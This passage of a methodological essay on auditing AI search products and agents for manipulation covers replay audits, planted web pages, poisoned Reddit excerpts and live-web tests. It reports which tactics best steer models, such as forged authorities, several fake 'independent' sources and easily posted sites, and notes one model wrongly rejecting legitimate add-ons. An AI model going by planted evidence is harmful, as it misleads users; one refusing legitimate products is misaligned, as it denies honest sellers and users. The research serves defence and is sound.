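The planted page is equally persuasive in all three cases, yet its measured effect ranges from 2 to 19 points. An audit of only obscure products, with a few thin pages as the other evidence, could find large effects that would not carry over to mattresses or credit cards. Neumark made a similar point about hiring. If real applicants vary widely but the fictitious ones all have about the same qualifications, a gap caused by unequal spread may reflect the study's design more than how firms treat real applicants.

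The solution is similar here too. The auditor deliberately varies the strength of the rival evidence and reports the effect at each level. Varying the honest evidence for the target brand also provides a scale for the results. For example, the audit might show that an invented award raises the recommendation rate as much as three genuine independent reviews. Readers can understand that comparison more easily than a number of percentage points, and it may hold up better across topics.

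This matters most when an auditor compares two search products. One might show an effect of 19 points and the other 4, even though both gave the planted page the same weight, because the second found stronger competing pages. The second product is still harder to manipulate on that question, which is a real difference for users, but its model may not be better at judging evidence. Giving both models the same stored pages would help show whether it is.

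The problem Heckman and Siegelman identified applies fully when an auditor compares a real brand with an invented one. The model has learned more about the real brand, so its answers about that brand may vary less from run to run, and the same planted page could have a larger or smaller effect depending on how high the bar for a recommendation is. Pairing two invented brands reduces this problem, and tossing a coin to choose which one to promote prevents any remaining difference from consistently favouring one arm.

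### Matched and unmatched designs

An auditor can ask each question in both arms (a matched audit) or randomly assign each question to only one arm (an unmatched audit). Matching removes differences between questions from the comparison and usually adds statistical power. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) gives sample-size calculations for matched tests.

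Researchers who study employers sometimes avoid matching, because two similar applications may arouse suspicion or compete with each other. Neither problem arises when a model answers from stored pages in two separate sessions, because nothing from one session reaches the other, so I would match on the question by default. The choice is harder on the live web, where the same system can find both test pages.

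Matching can also make an audit too uniform. Lahey and Beasley discuss this as the "limited template problem" in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*. Suppose an auditor writes one review page and produces 200 pairs from it by changing the brand name. Each comparison is fair, but all 200 share whatever is peculiar to that page. Perhaps its layout makes an award unusually prominent, or one of its phrases triggers a spam filter. The audit then measures the effect of that one page precisely but provides little evidence about the kind of page it was meant to represent.

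The hiring audits that Heckman examined point to the same risk with human testers. In 53 audits by one pair of testers in Denver, the black tester alone got the job ten times and the white tester alone never did. In 18 audits by another pair, the white tester alone got the job five times and the black tester alone never did. The pairs may have visited different employers, and the numbers are small, but a study using only the first pair would have reached a very different result for Denver from one using only the second.

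Auditors can avoid the problem by writing many templates, or by building each page from a random combination of interchangeable parts. The US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Resume Audit Experiment Computer Program* does this for job applications. The researcher enters a general template and its possible components, and the program generates the résumés. It can also produce other documents, such as cover letters, and the same approach would work for product pages. The two pages in a pair should share every randomly chosen part except the one under test. Pairs then differ from one another, which makes the result apply more broadly, while the pages within each pair stay matched.

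The auditor should also vary the wording of the question. Gaebler and colleagues retested GPT-3.5 with several reworded instructions, and then with a mostly White school district in West Virginia in place of the Texas one. The general pattern persisted each time, which made it less likely that one phrasing or district had produced the result. However, they ran these checks on only one of their eight models.

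### Fixed behaviour in an audit of X

Personalised products pose another matching problem, because what a user does affects what they see next. An older and a younger user may get different posts on a social network because of their ages or because they like different things. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes on X. The study ran 1,120 accounts, each operated by the language model GPT-4o, from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28.

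They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. For every post, the model received the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All 80 accounts therefore followed the same rule of behaviour. Morosini and colleagues then split them at random into four groups of 20. One group was the baseline, and each of the others differed from it in a single signal: the birth date on the account, a display name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in a different place. In their notation, the quantity of interest is

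Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₁ and s₀ are the two values of the signal, and π is the rule of behaviour, which is the same on both sides. In a comparison of real users, π would usually change along with s.

Two accounts that follow the same rule will still like different posts if they see different posts, and their feeds may then drift further apart. The measured effect includes this feedback, which is appropriate if the aim is to learn what a user would experience over several weeks. A more serious limitation is that the researchers could not confirm that X had detected the signals. X receives the birth date directly, but it would have to infer gender from a display name and location from an internet address. If X did not infer gender, an effect of zero would not show whether it treats men and women differently.

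Morosini and colleagues measured how much more common each type of content was in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Only two of the 18 estimated effects were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis of no effect for all six types of content. The same change of signal increased a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the average concealed both effects. Each group had only 20 accounts, and they treat the persona results as exploratory.

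The same thing could happen in a manipulation audit. A planted page might raise a brand's recommendation rate by 15 points for people who ask about price but, by making the system more cautious about the brand, lower it by 15 points for people who ask about safety. The average effect would be zero. An auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance which kinds of question to include, building enough pairs for each, and reporting the results for each kind separately.

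### When one half of a pair affects the other

Paired comparisons normally assume that what happens to one member of a pair doesn't affect the other. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, found that this assumption fails in hiring studies. He reanalysed several experiments in which researchers sent more than one fictitious application to the same vacancy. Applicants who happened to compete against stronger fictitious applicants received more callbacks.

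That is surprising, because one might expect a strong rival to take the callback. That can also happen, especially when few real people apply and the researcher's two applications make up much of the pool. Either way, the difference in callbacks between the two applicants reflects both how the employer responds to each of them and how the employer responds to the pool the researcher has created.

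Two test pages in one search index can interfere in both of these ways. As Jiang and colleagues found, ChatGPT cites only a few of the pages it retrieves, so a page about one twin might push out a page about the other. On the other hand, a page promoting one unfamiliar brand might lead the system to search for similar brands and find its twin. Suppose the system recommends each twin in 10% of runs when the auditor promotes neither, and promotion raises the rate for one of them to 25%. The true effect is 15 points, but the comparison between twins could give a different figure:

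| | Promoted twin | Unpromoted twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| The twins compete | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Promotion helps both | 25% | 14% | 11 points |

The simplest check for interference between twins is to leave some pairs with neither twin promoted. If the unpromoted twins in the other pairs do better or worse than the twins in these pairs, promoting one twin is affecting the other, and the untouched pairs provide a cleaner control rate. The auditor can also put the twins in separate but similar markets, such as desk lamps and floor lamps, so that no single question is likely to retrieve both. The twins then match less closely, so the auditor needs more pairs and must randomly choose which market gets the promotion in each.

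Interference can also occur between pairs. If an auditor publishes pages about 50 invented mattress brands, each page competes with the auditor's other pages as well as with real ones. The measured effect would then apply to a web full of test pages rather than to the ordinary web. Spreading the pairs over many topics reduces this problem and broadens the audit.

Sometimes the loss to the other twin is also worth measuring, because a manipulator who gains recommendations usually takes them from someone else, and a regulator may care about the honest seller who lost them. In that case, the auditor should report each twin's change relative to the untouched pairs. In the competing example, the manipulated twin gains 15 points and the other loses 5.

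Interference was also a risk in the audit of X. Each account had four sessions a day on each of the two feeds, and liking a post in one feed may have changed what the other showed. Morosini and colleagues reasoned that this would make the feeds more alike, so their comparison would understate the difference. They still found that toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed.

### Order, fresh sessions and memory

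Even well-matched pairs can give a biased result if the auditor always runs the control first. Suppose a product is becoming more likely to recommend the brand for unrelated reasons, and the rate rises by 2 percentage points between the two runs. Every pair will then overstate the effect by 2 points. Counterbalancing means running the control first in half of the pairs and the treated version first in the rest. The drift then adds 2 points to the effect in one group and subtracts 2 in the other, so it cancels out on average. The auditor should choose at random which pairs get which order and shuffle the order in which the pairs run, because a fixed alternation could coincide with something else that alternates, such as busy and quiet hours on the provider's servers.

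Names and positions also need to be balanced. If a question asks the system to compare two twins, the twin mentioned first in the question may have an advantage, so each should come first equally often. With stored pages, the auditor can also promote each twin in turn. Two question orders and two choices of promoted twin make four versions. Running all four in equal numbers separates the effect of promotion from any general preference for a name or position.

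Memory can bias the measured effect even when the order of runs is counterbalanced. Many assistants keep information from earlier conversations, and an agent may save notes or files that it reads again later. Exposure to the planted page can therefore affect later control runs, and counterbalancing doesn't cancel this error because an ordinary control run has no similar effect on later treated runs. Suppose the true rates are 25% in the treated arm and 10% in the control arm, but the control rate rises to 16% when the control run follows a treated one. If half of the pairs run in each order, the average control rate is 13% and the measured effect is 12 points instead of 15.

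Each half should therefore start in a fresh session, with memory switched off, no cookies or saved files, and a separate account if the product personalises its answers. The auditor can test whether this worked by comparing control runs that came first with control runs that came second. In the example, rates of 10% and 16% would reveal the leak, provided there were enough runs to distinguish the difference from chance and the product had not changed between the two. If the leak remains, the auditor can use only the first run of each pair. Those runs form an unmatched audit with half as much data, but no earlier run has affected them.

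A fresh account is also unlike most users' accounts. Morosini and colleagues point out that X may give more or less weight to profile signals for new accounts than for established users. An assistant with months of history showing that its user distrusts advertising might likewise respond differently to a planted page. To study established users, the auditor can build the same history on a group of accounts before the test, then randomly assign them to the two arms.

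## Replaying a task with altered search results

An auditor who wants two runs to differ in a single page can work from stored search results. This is a replay audit. The manipulated page never goes on the web, and the work has four steps:

1. Run each test question through a search engine and save the results: titles, addresses, short excerpts and page text.
2. Have the model answer from the saved results unchanged. This is the control run.
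3. Replace one or more results with manipulated pages and have the model answer again. This is the treated run.
4. Score both answers without knowing which run produced which.

Saved results rarely cover every query that a model writes. SearchGEO, the test framework behind Chen and colleagues' study, therefore compares each new query with the saved ones and returns the results for the closest match. If no saved query is close enough, it runs a live Google search and adds nothing to the results. For the model's first search, it always returns the results for the main question, so the manipulated material appears in every treated run that includes a search.

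The live searches make the paired runs somewhat less comparable, since Google may return different pages in each. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.9 searches per run, about 1.6 of them live, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.3, almost none of them live. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided live searches altogether in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They collected 72,039 real pages, let ten models search only within that collection, and added 770 manipulated pages for the treated runs. Each condition had its own cache, so no page could carry over from one to another. The drawback is that a model can find only what the auditor has collected.

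Fully blind scoring is hard because a judge of endorsement must know which product to look for, and if the product is invented, an answer that mentions it almost certainly came from a treated run. Chen and colleagues also used a judge that received only the question and the answer, and rated how credible the answer seemed. In the control arm, their endorsement judge once wrongly marked an answer about vitamin D as recommending the target, and they corrected the label by hand. An auditor who corrects labels in one arm should check the other just as closely.

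### One forged authority or several apparent witnesses

SearchGEO has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Chen and colleagues invented a product or service for each question that a manipulator might want to promote. They ran 13 models on every question, once with the real search results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 runs per model and 4,004 overall.

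| Manipulation | Results replaced | Average attack success, 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with commands to the model | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text with false evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search excerpt for a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
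| Three sources linked by citations | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Across all six kinds of manipulation, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Several developers have since released newer models, so the ranking of models is less useful than the pattern across kinds of manipulation.

Planting false evidence worked far better than planting instructions. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 18.2% of runs when hidden text presented a false finding, and in 2.3% when text hidden in the same places told it to recommend the target.

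In the table, several sources may have done better than one because there were more of them, or because replacing three results also removed three real pages that might have recommended something else. A follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash helps to separate these explanations. When the researchers added a second and third copy of the same forged authority, the success rate barely changed. When they used one, two and then three apparently independent sources, it rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. The model therefore seems to have responded to the number of apparently independent sources, not to repetition or the loss of real pages.

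The position of the planted sources made no statistically significant difference. Three independent sources succeeded in 77% of runs at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With only about 44 questions per position, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The main experiment appears to have used the same arrangement, with three sources at the top, and the success rate there was 73%.

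Sources linked by citations succeeded in 66% of runs about consumer technology but only 18% of those about finance. SearchGEO did not test a page with a plain, accurate description of the invented product, so its success rates include any recommendations that such a page would have produced.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the manipulated pages, and people then edited them. To check whether it mattered which model wrote the pages, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample and found that at most one result changed. However, they tested the rewritten pages on GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly all the manipulation, so the check provides little evidence about how Gemini would respond to pages written by a different model.

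The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per run on average, and the researchers suspect that it relied mostly on what it had learned in training. Such a model will tend to reject an invented brand even if it judges evidence poorly, so its score might not carry over to real brands.

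Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of zero also has a margin of error, and it does not extend to other models from the same company. In the test by Bi and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 recommended an invented brand in 30% of the runs in which it saw planted pages that only asserted the brand's merits, and in 52% when the pages added apparent support such as ratings, certifications and reports. That test used different questions and pages from SearchGEO's, so the gap between the two Claude models may not mean that resistance has declined.

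### Partial shifts, defences and wrongful rejection

An answer can move towards the manipulator's aim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues had a judge rate this movement from 0 (full agreement with a reference answer) to 1 (complete adoption of the manipulator's claim). Control answers already averaged 0.106, partly because some reference answers on health were more cautious than current medical guidelines, so the researchers subtracted the score of the control run for the same model and question.

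Sources linked by citations failed to win a recommendation in 359 runs, but the answer's score still moved by at least 0.3 in 54 of them (15.0%). The rate was 9.6% for one forged authority, 8.8% for three independent sources, and between 2.5% and 2.7% for the three weakest kinds of manipulation. The weakest kinds hardly ever worked, so their rates roughly show how often the score moves that far by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score moved that far in 8 of 264 treated runs (3.0%), which is close to the chance rate and may not reflect any influence.

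The researchers then tested two changes to the software around three of the more vulnerable models. The first added a warning telling the model to rank sources by reliability, seek independent confirmation and treat web content as potentially hostile. The second used the default set-up of OpenClaw, the agent program.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With the warning | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
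| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, but not against every attack. For Gemini 3 Flash, it reduced the success rate of hidden false evidence from 18.2% to zero but did not reduce that of sources linked by citations, which went from 65.9% to 68.2%. OpenClaw more than doubled the success rate of a forged authority against Gemini, from 27.3% to 59.1%, but lowered it against the other two models. Chen and colleagues did not establish which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

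They also had to instruct OpenClaw to search. Without that instruction, it searched in only 29% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3% with MiniMax M2.7. A user with the default settings would therefore have encountered the planted pages far less often than the table implies.

Bi and colleagues tested a similar warning on ten models and found that its benefits varied widely. Models looked up and read new independent evidence about the suspect brand in 17% of runs with the warning, compared with about 2% without it. They still recommended the brand in 29% to 39% of runs with the warning, depending on how sophisticated the planted pages were. The warning also made every model's answers somewhat less useful, according to a judge that did not know which brands were fake.

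The way a program searches can matter as much as a warning. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added one unreliable page to five real search results and tested 17 models on 300 cases, covering risks from hidden advertising to misinformation. GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs when the program simply supplied the search results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could choose its own searches and to 57.4% in a program that searched in several rounds. Bi and colleagues found that two newer models also recommended fewer fake brands when they could keep searching than when they were simply given results. A replay that gives the model one fixed set of pages therefore probably overstates how often a searching agent is misled.

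Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the planted page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same model behaved safely without the page. This filter removes cases that could never work and makes the set useful for comparing models. But because it discards pages that failed to mislead Qwen3-8B, the resulting success rates do not estimate how often an ordinary unreliable page misleads a model.

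A model that resists manipulation can also wrongly reject legitimate products, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with OpenClaw and its add-ons. Chen and colleagues changed four of those ten scenarios so that the add-on would only read information, for example by reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight. The wrongful rejections then disappeared, although the model still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. It also made no wrongful rejections in three questions about another agent program and eight about ordinary developer tools. The problem therefore seems to have depended on both OpenClaw and how much harm the add-on could do. The researchers did not measure wrongful rejection on the 44 main questions, so it is unknown whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every manipulation attempt there, would also have rejected honest sellers.

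### Predicting the effect of 45 documents from five

Replaying long tasks for every model and question is expensive. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, examined whether a short test could identify which combinations of model and question need a full replay. The documents were short synthetic posts that argued for remote work, argued for office work or took a neutral position. None contained instructions to the model or false records, so the study concerns one-sided selection of evidence, which a manipulator could achieve by flooding the web with opinions.

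Each model made six decisions, such as where a company's employees should work and whether it should expand its offices. Every decision had three options, scored 0 for the most office-centred, 1 for a mixture and 2 for the most remote-centred. Usman compared decisions after five pro-office posts with decisions after five pro-remote posts of matching strength and tone:

Δ = average score after pro-office posts − average score after pro-remote posts

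A negative Δ means the model followed the evidence it received. If it chose the mixed option (scored 1) after pro-office posts and the remote option (scored 2) after pro-remote posts, Δ would be 1 − 2 = −1. Usman then repeated the comparison with 45 different posts, of which 35 took the chosen side and 10 were neutral. He used the five-post Δ as the prediction for the 45-post Δ.

The main test used three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download, that Usman had kept out of the development of the method. Testing three models on six decisions gave 18 combinations. The short and long results had a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean they ranked the combinations identically. The average prediction error was 0.167, compared with 0.436 for always predicting no effect. Some decisions might be easier to influence in any model, so Usman also predicted each effect from the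 average for the same decision in other models. That gave an error of 0.369, which suggests that the short test captured something specific to each model.

The five-post test was better at confirming susceptibility than at ruling it out. Usman counted an effect of at least 0.20 in either direction as material. The five-post test flagged nine of the 18 combinations, and all nine had a material effect with 45 posts. Four of the nine it did not flag also had one. For example, the model Apertus hardly responded to five posts about how to organise teams (−0.05) but responded clearly to 45 (−0.35). An auditor could use the short test to decide where to start, but would still need to run the full test on a sample of the combinations it did not flag.

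The models read the 45 posts in batches, as in a social-media feed, and reacted to each one. When Usman instead supplied all the posts at once as retrieved documents, which is closer to AI search, the five-post test was a weaker predictor, with a correlation across seven models of 0.631 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). A separate test on three OpenAI models inside Codex, the company's coding agent, gave a correlation of 0.951, but the 45-post effects were small and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

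Usman also gave the models a balanced set of 45 documents and compared their decisions with those they made without any documents. The average shift ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 across models. Even a balanced set of documents can therefore change a decision, which is a good reason for the control arm of a replay audit to include real search results instead of none.

Researchers have so far tried the method on only one subject. A language model wrote the posts, and no human readers rated how persuasive they were. An auditor studying medical or financial questions would have to build a new set of mirrored documents and check the predictions again.

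### Waiting for the system to retrieve the page

SearchGEO guarantees that the model sees the planted page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), of Cornell Tech, removed part of this guarantee in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied deep-research systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They altered a page only when the system had retrieved it through its own searches, so the manipulation had no effect if the system never found the page.

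The researchers tested three open-source systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. All three used Google results and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. For each system and topic, the researchers identified the page of user-written content that the system retrieved most often, typically a Reddit thread. They then took the page's short excerpt in the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service.

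| System | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented product, all runs | Named it, runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% applies only to runs that retrieved the page. Across all runs, the range was 22% to 37%, which is closer to what a manipulator would gain by publishing the page. Both ranges count any mention of the product, whereas SearchGEO counted only recommendations.

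Even the lower range probably overstates what a manipulator could expect, because Zhang and colleagues chose each page after seeing what the systems retrieved for the same questions. When they later ran Co-STORM on 460 more varied questions about supplements, it retrieved altered material in 21.5% of runs and named the invented compound in 10%.

The test also depended on the added words appearing in the search excerpt. On the live web, the search engine chooses the excerpt and might leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The researchers therefore put a passage of about 130 words at the end of full Reddit threads, and the systems still named the product in 30% to 53% of runs that retrieved an altered thread. Neither version tested whether moderators would have deleted the comment before a search engine indexed it.

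For two commercial systems, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, Zhang and colleagues recorded only which pages the reports cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations but only 0.4% (3) of OpenAI's 748. The Gemini figure suggests that a manipulator could reach its reports through such pages, but it doesn't measure how often Gemini would repeat a planted claim. The low OpenAI figure doesn't prove that the system is safe from manipulation, because a system may read pages it does not cite.

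The researchers said they went no further because they could not intercept searches that run on the companies' own servers, and because they considered the alternative, publishing false content, unethical. They said this "would pollute the public information environment".

Some press coverage conflated the two parts of the study. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* made clear that the researchers had manipulated only the open-source systems. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the result as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, which the experiments did not test.

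### From stored results to the consumer product

Replay gives an auditor closer control than any test on the live web. Both runs can use the same saved pages, and the auditor can vary one feature at a time, as SearchGEO did with the number of sources. Other researchers can repeat the test on new models with the same material. Replay also keeps test pages offline, so nobody looking for medical advice will come across a fake treatment the auditor made up. *Lazy Grounding*, a 2026 study of search agents, kept its misleading documents offline even though they were accurate, because they could have contaminated later tests once search engines had indexed them.

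The main limitation of replay is that it usually doesn't measure how often a live search would return the manipulated sources. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 73% of runs when given three apparently independent sources. If a live search returned all three in only 5% of runs, and those runs were otherwise typical, publishing them would raise the recommendation rate by about 3.6 percentage points (0.05 × 73). One forged authority led to a recommendation in only 27% of runs, but if the search returned it in 20% of runs, it would add about 5.5 points, making it more effective despite being less persuasive. A replay audit can rank kinds of manipulation by how strongly they affect a model that sees them, but ranking them by what a manipulator would gain also requires retrieval rates.

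Auditors can make replay more realistic by making planted pages compete with the original search results. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), the software mixed the extra documents with Google's results for each query, sorted them all by how closely they matched the query, and showed the model only the top few. This sorting differed from Google's, which also depends on signals such as links from other sites.

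Replay audits also usually reach the model through a programming interface (API), with search tools and instructions that the auditor supplies. The consumer product may behave differently. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found differences between the API and the consumer product in the sources displayed, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found differences in test scores. SearchGEO's result for Gemini 3 Flash therefore applies to that model in the researchers' own program, and Google's search product could be more or less resistant to manipulation.

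Dong and colleagues excluded commercial search products from their study because they could not alter what the products' search tools returned. They note that the companies' own testers could. A provider could therefore run a replay audit on the product its customers use, while outside auditors can test whether a new page would manipulate that product only by publishing one that its search engine will find.

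## Publishing test pages on the live web

In a live test, the auditor publishes a page and checks whether the product's own search system finds it. The test covers the stages that a replay leaves out, but the auditor cannot control rival pages, the timing of indexing or copies on other sites. The most detailed example comes from Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, who in March and April 2026 tested the ordinary user interfaces of ten products: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese products Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek.

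### Choosing where to publish

Liu and colleagues first recorded which sites each AI product cites. They asked each one 120 questions once, in random order and in new conversations. The questions were in Chinese and English and covered products, technical documentation, news and personal experience. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

Some products relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. The average overlap between two products' top-20 lists was equivalent to sharing about seven sites. Ownership seems to explain part of this. Wenxin belongs to Baidu, and 24.4% of its citations went to Baidu's own sites, nearly 14 times those sites' share of the other products' citations.

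The researchers then checked whether a stranger could publish on the sites the products favoured. On each of 22 publishing platforms, they tried to open three accounts and post up to 20 harmless items from each. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 published new posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit, the site that Google's AI search and Grok cited most, was harder to use because it restricted accounts without an established reputation and its communities were strict about deleting posts.

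Because of this mapping, the study measures what a well-informed manipulator could achieve. To measure how an ordinary new page would fare, an auditor should choose sites at random from those that accept posts.

### Prior presence and markers

The main test had three topics. Two were made up: an engineering protocol for spacecraft fuel tanks and an ergonomic keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

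Before publishing anything, the researchers asked all ten products about the topics and calculated what they call prior knowledge density:

prior knowledge density = products giving a substantive answer / products asked

An answer counted as substantive if it made at least one factual claim specific to the topic. Two researchers judged the answers independently, and if they could not resolve a disagreement, they counted the answer as substantive. The web already had plenty of material about AI and programmers, so for that topic they checked for their planned markers instead. They required a score below 0.05, which in practice meant zero, because with ten products the score moves in steps of 0.1.

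The check is convincing because the markers were very unlikely to appear by coincidence. They included the names of nonexistent institutes, invented report numbers and precise made-up statistics. A common phrase could be absent from all ten clean answers by chance, so its absence would prove little. Software searched the answers for the markers, and two researchers reviewed possible paraphrases, leaving out any they could not agree on.

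### Seven days of questions

The researchers published 27 articles in April 2026, one on each topic at nine sites. Every day for a week, they asked each product five questions per topic, starting with general information and ending with a decision such as whether to buy. Of the 1,004 responses, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

The results varied greatly by topic:

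| Topic | Products that cited an article | Responses citing one | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The two right-hand columns count each product's responses only from the day it first cited an article on that topic. This excludes the delay before indexing, but also every product that never cited the articles. If the 1,004 responses were spread evenly over the three topics, planted articles appeared in about 39% of all responses about the protocol, 9% of those about the keyboard and 5% of those about programmers. These lower figures better describe what a manipulator would gain in the first week.

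The higher rates can be misleading. Yuanbao cited an article about the protocol in 100% of responses after its first citation, but there were only five such responses. Over the full week, it cited such an article in about one response in seven.

Products also differed in which articles they cited and whether they repeated the markers. Perplexity cited the protocol articles in 13 responses and never repeated a marker, while Doubao cited them in 30 and repeated a marker in 23. Qwen did not cite the protocol articles but cited articles about the keyboard in 20 responses. DeepSeek cited nothing on any of the three topics, although it had given citations for 86.7% of the mapping questions.

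The weak result for the debate about programmers is consistent with existing coverage crowding out a new page. However, the keyboard did much worse than the protocol even though both were equally new to the web, so prior coverage of the topic cannot fully explain the results. Perhaps shopping questions retrieved pages about real keyboards, while a question asking what the protocol was could retrieve little besides the test page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of novelty, competition and question type because all three changed together.

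They then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a photography project. They published one article per topic on each of the three sites that had worked best in the main test. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the articles and 28.8% contained a marker. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker. The exception was a storage box whose name the products seem to have misread.

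The "nine of ten" result is weaker than it sounds, because one response out of 210 was enough for a topic to count as a success. The citation rates, which ranged from 22% to 58% for the nine successful topics, are more informative. All ten topics were invented, so the replication does not show that the method works on contested subjects. The published lists also give the theme park and the photography project the same two marker figures, 2,874 participants and 41,680 images, so neither figure alone could identify which article an answer had drawn on.

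In a separate test, Liu and colleagues paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts with a history of unrelated commercial posts. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. Because they made only one purchase, the test shows that such a service can work but not how often.

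### Citations to deleted articles

The researchers kept asking questions about the original three topics for 15 days. They deleted the articles on day 11, after asking that day's questions. Removing a treatment is a common way to strengthen a before-and-after comparison, because an outcome that rises when the treatment starts and falls when it stops is less likely to be a coincidence.

Citations to the articles fell after deletion but did not stop entirely. Citations to the articles about programmers had stopped by day 12, while Doubao was still citing the protocol articles on days 12 to 15. Qwen cited the keyboard articles before deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterwards. The researchers suggest that the products were using stored copies or out-of-date indexes.

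An auditor therefore cannot delete a page and treat the next day's answers as a control, because the page would still affect some products. The 15-day test was too short to show how long this effect lasts. On a single topic, the control has to come first, so the auditor also cannot counterbalance the order of the two conditions. A live audit needs a separate control topic, tested at the same time.

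### Five pairs of travel articles

Liu and colleagues used a paired design to test how much the choice of site matters. They chose five little-known travel destinations and wrote two articles about each, matched in length, structure and timing. They published one article on a site that the mapping had shown AI search products often cited, and the other on a site that the products rarely or never cited. The articles in each pair contained different markers and took opposite views of the destination.

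In all five pairs, the article on the popular site produced the first citation or marker. The researchers then added more articles on the less popular sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 articles before any product cited one or repeated a marker. The least successful, the researchers' own WordPress site, received no citations within a week even with 40 articles.

If the two sites in each pair had been equally likely to produce the first signal, the popular site would have come first in all five pairs only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This is reasonable evidence that something favoured the articles on popular sites, but it cannot show that the site itself was the cause.

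Liu and colleagues describe the assignment of opinions as counterbalanced, but in their published summaries the favourable article is on the popular site in all five pairs. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the site from the effect of the opinion. If the popular site gives an article an advantage of S and a favourable view gives it an advantage of V, each pair measures S + V. If the researchers had reversed the opinions in half of the pairs, those pairs would have measured S − V, and the average over all the pairs would have been S.

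| | Favourable article on popular site | Favourable article on unpopular site |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the article on the popular site | S + V | S − V |
| Pairs in the published summaries | 5 | 0 |

A large V seems unlikely, since there is no obvious reason why a search system would favor cheerful travel articles by so much. But each site also appeared with particular destinations, and a full design would have crossed destination, opinion and site. The researchers acknowledge that they did not do this, and they offer no general rule for how many posts on one site equal one on another. Timing also complicates the comparison with 20 or 40 articles, because those articles went up later, when the site had had more time to enter the indexes.

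Their test of article volume has a similar weakness. They published between one and 20 articles on the Chinese site Sohu, using a different invented product for each number of articles. Citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the product with 20, but differences between the products could explain some of the increase. One answer can also cite several articles, so total citations could rise even if no more answers were affected. A better test would randomly assign the number of articles across many topics and count the answers that cited at least one.

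### What a marker proves

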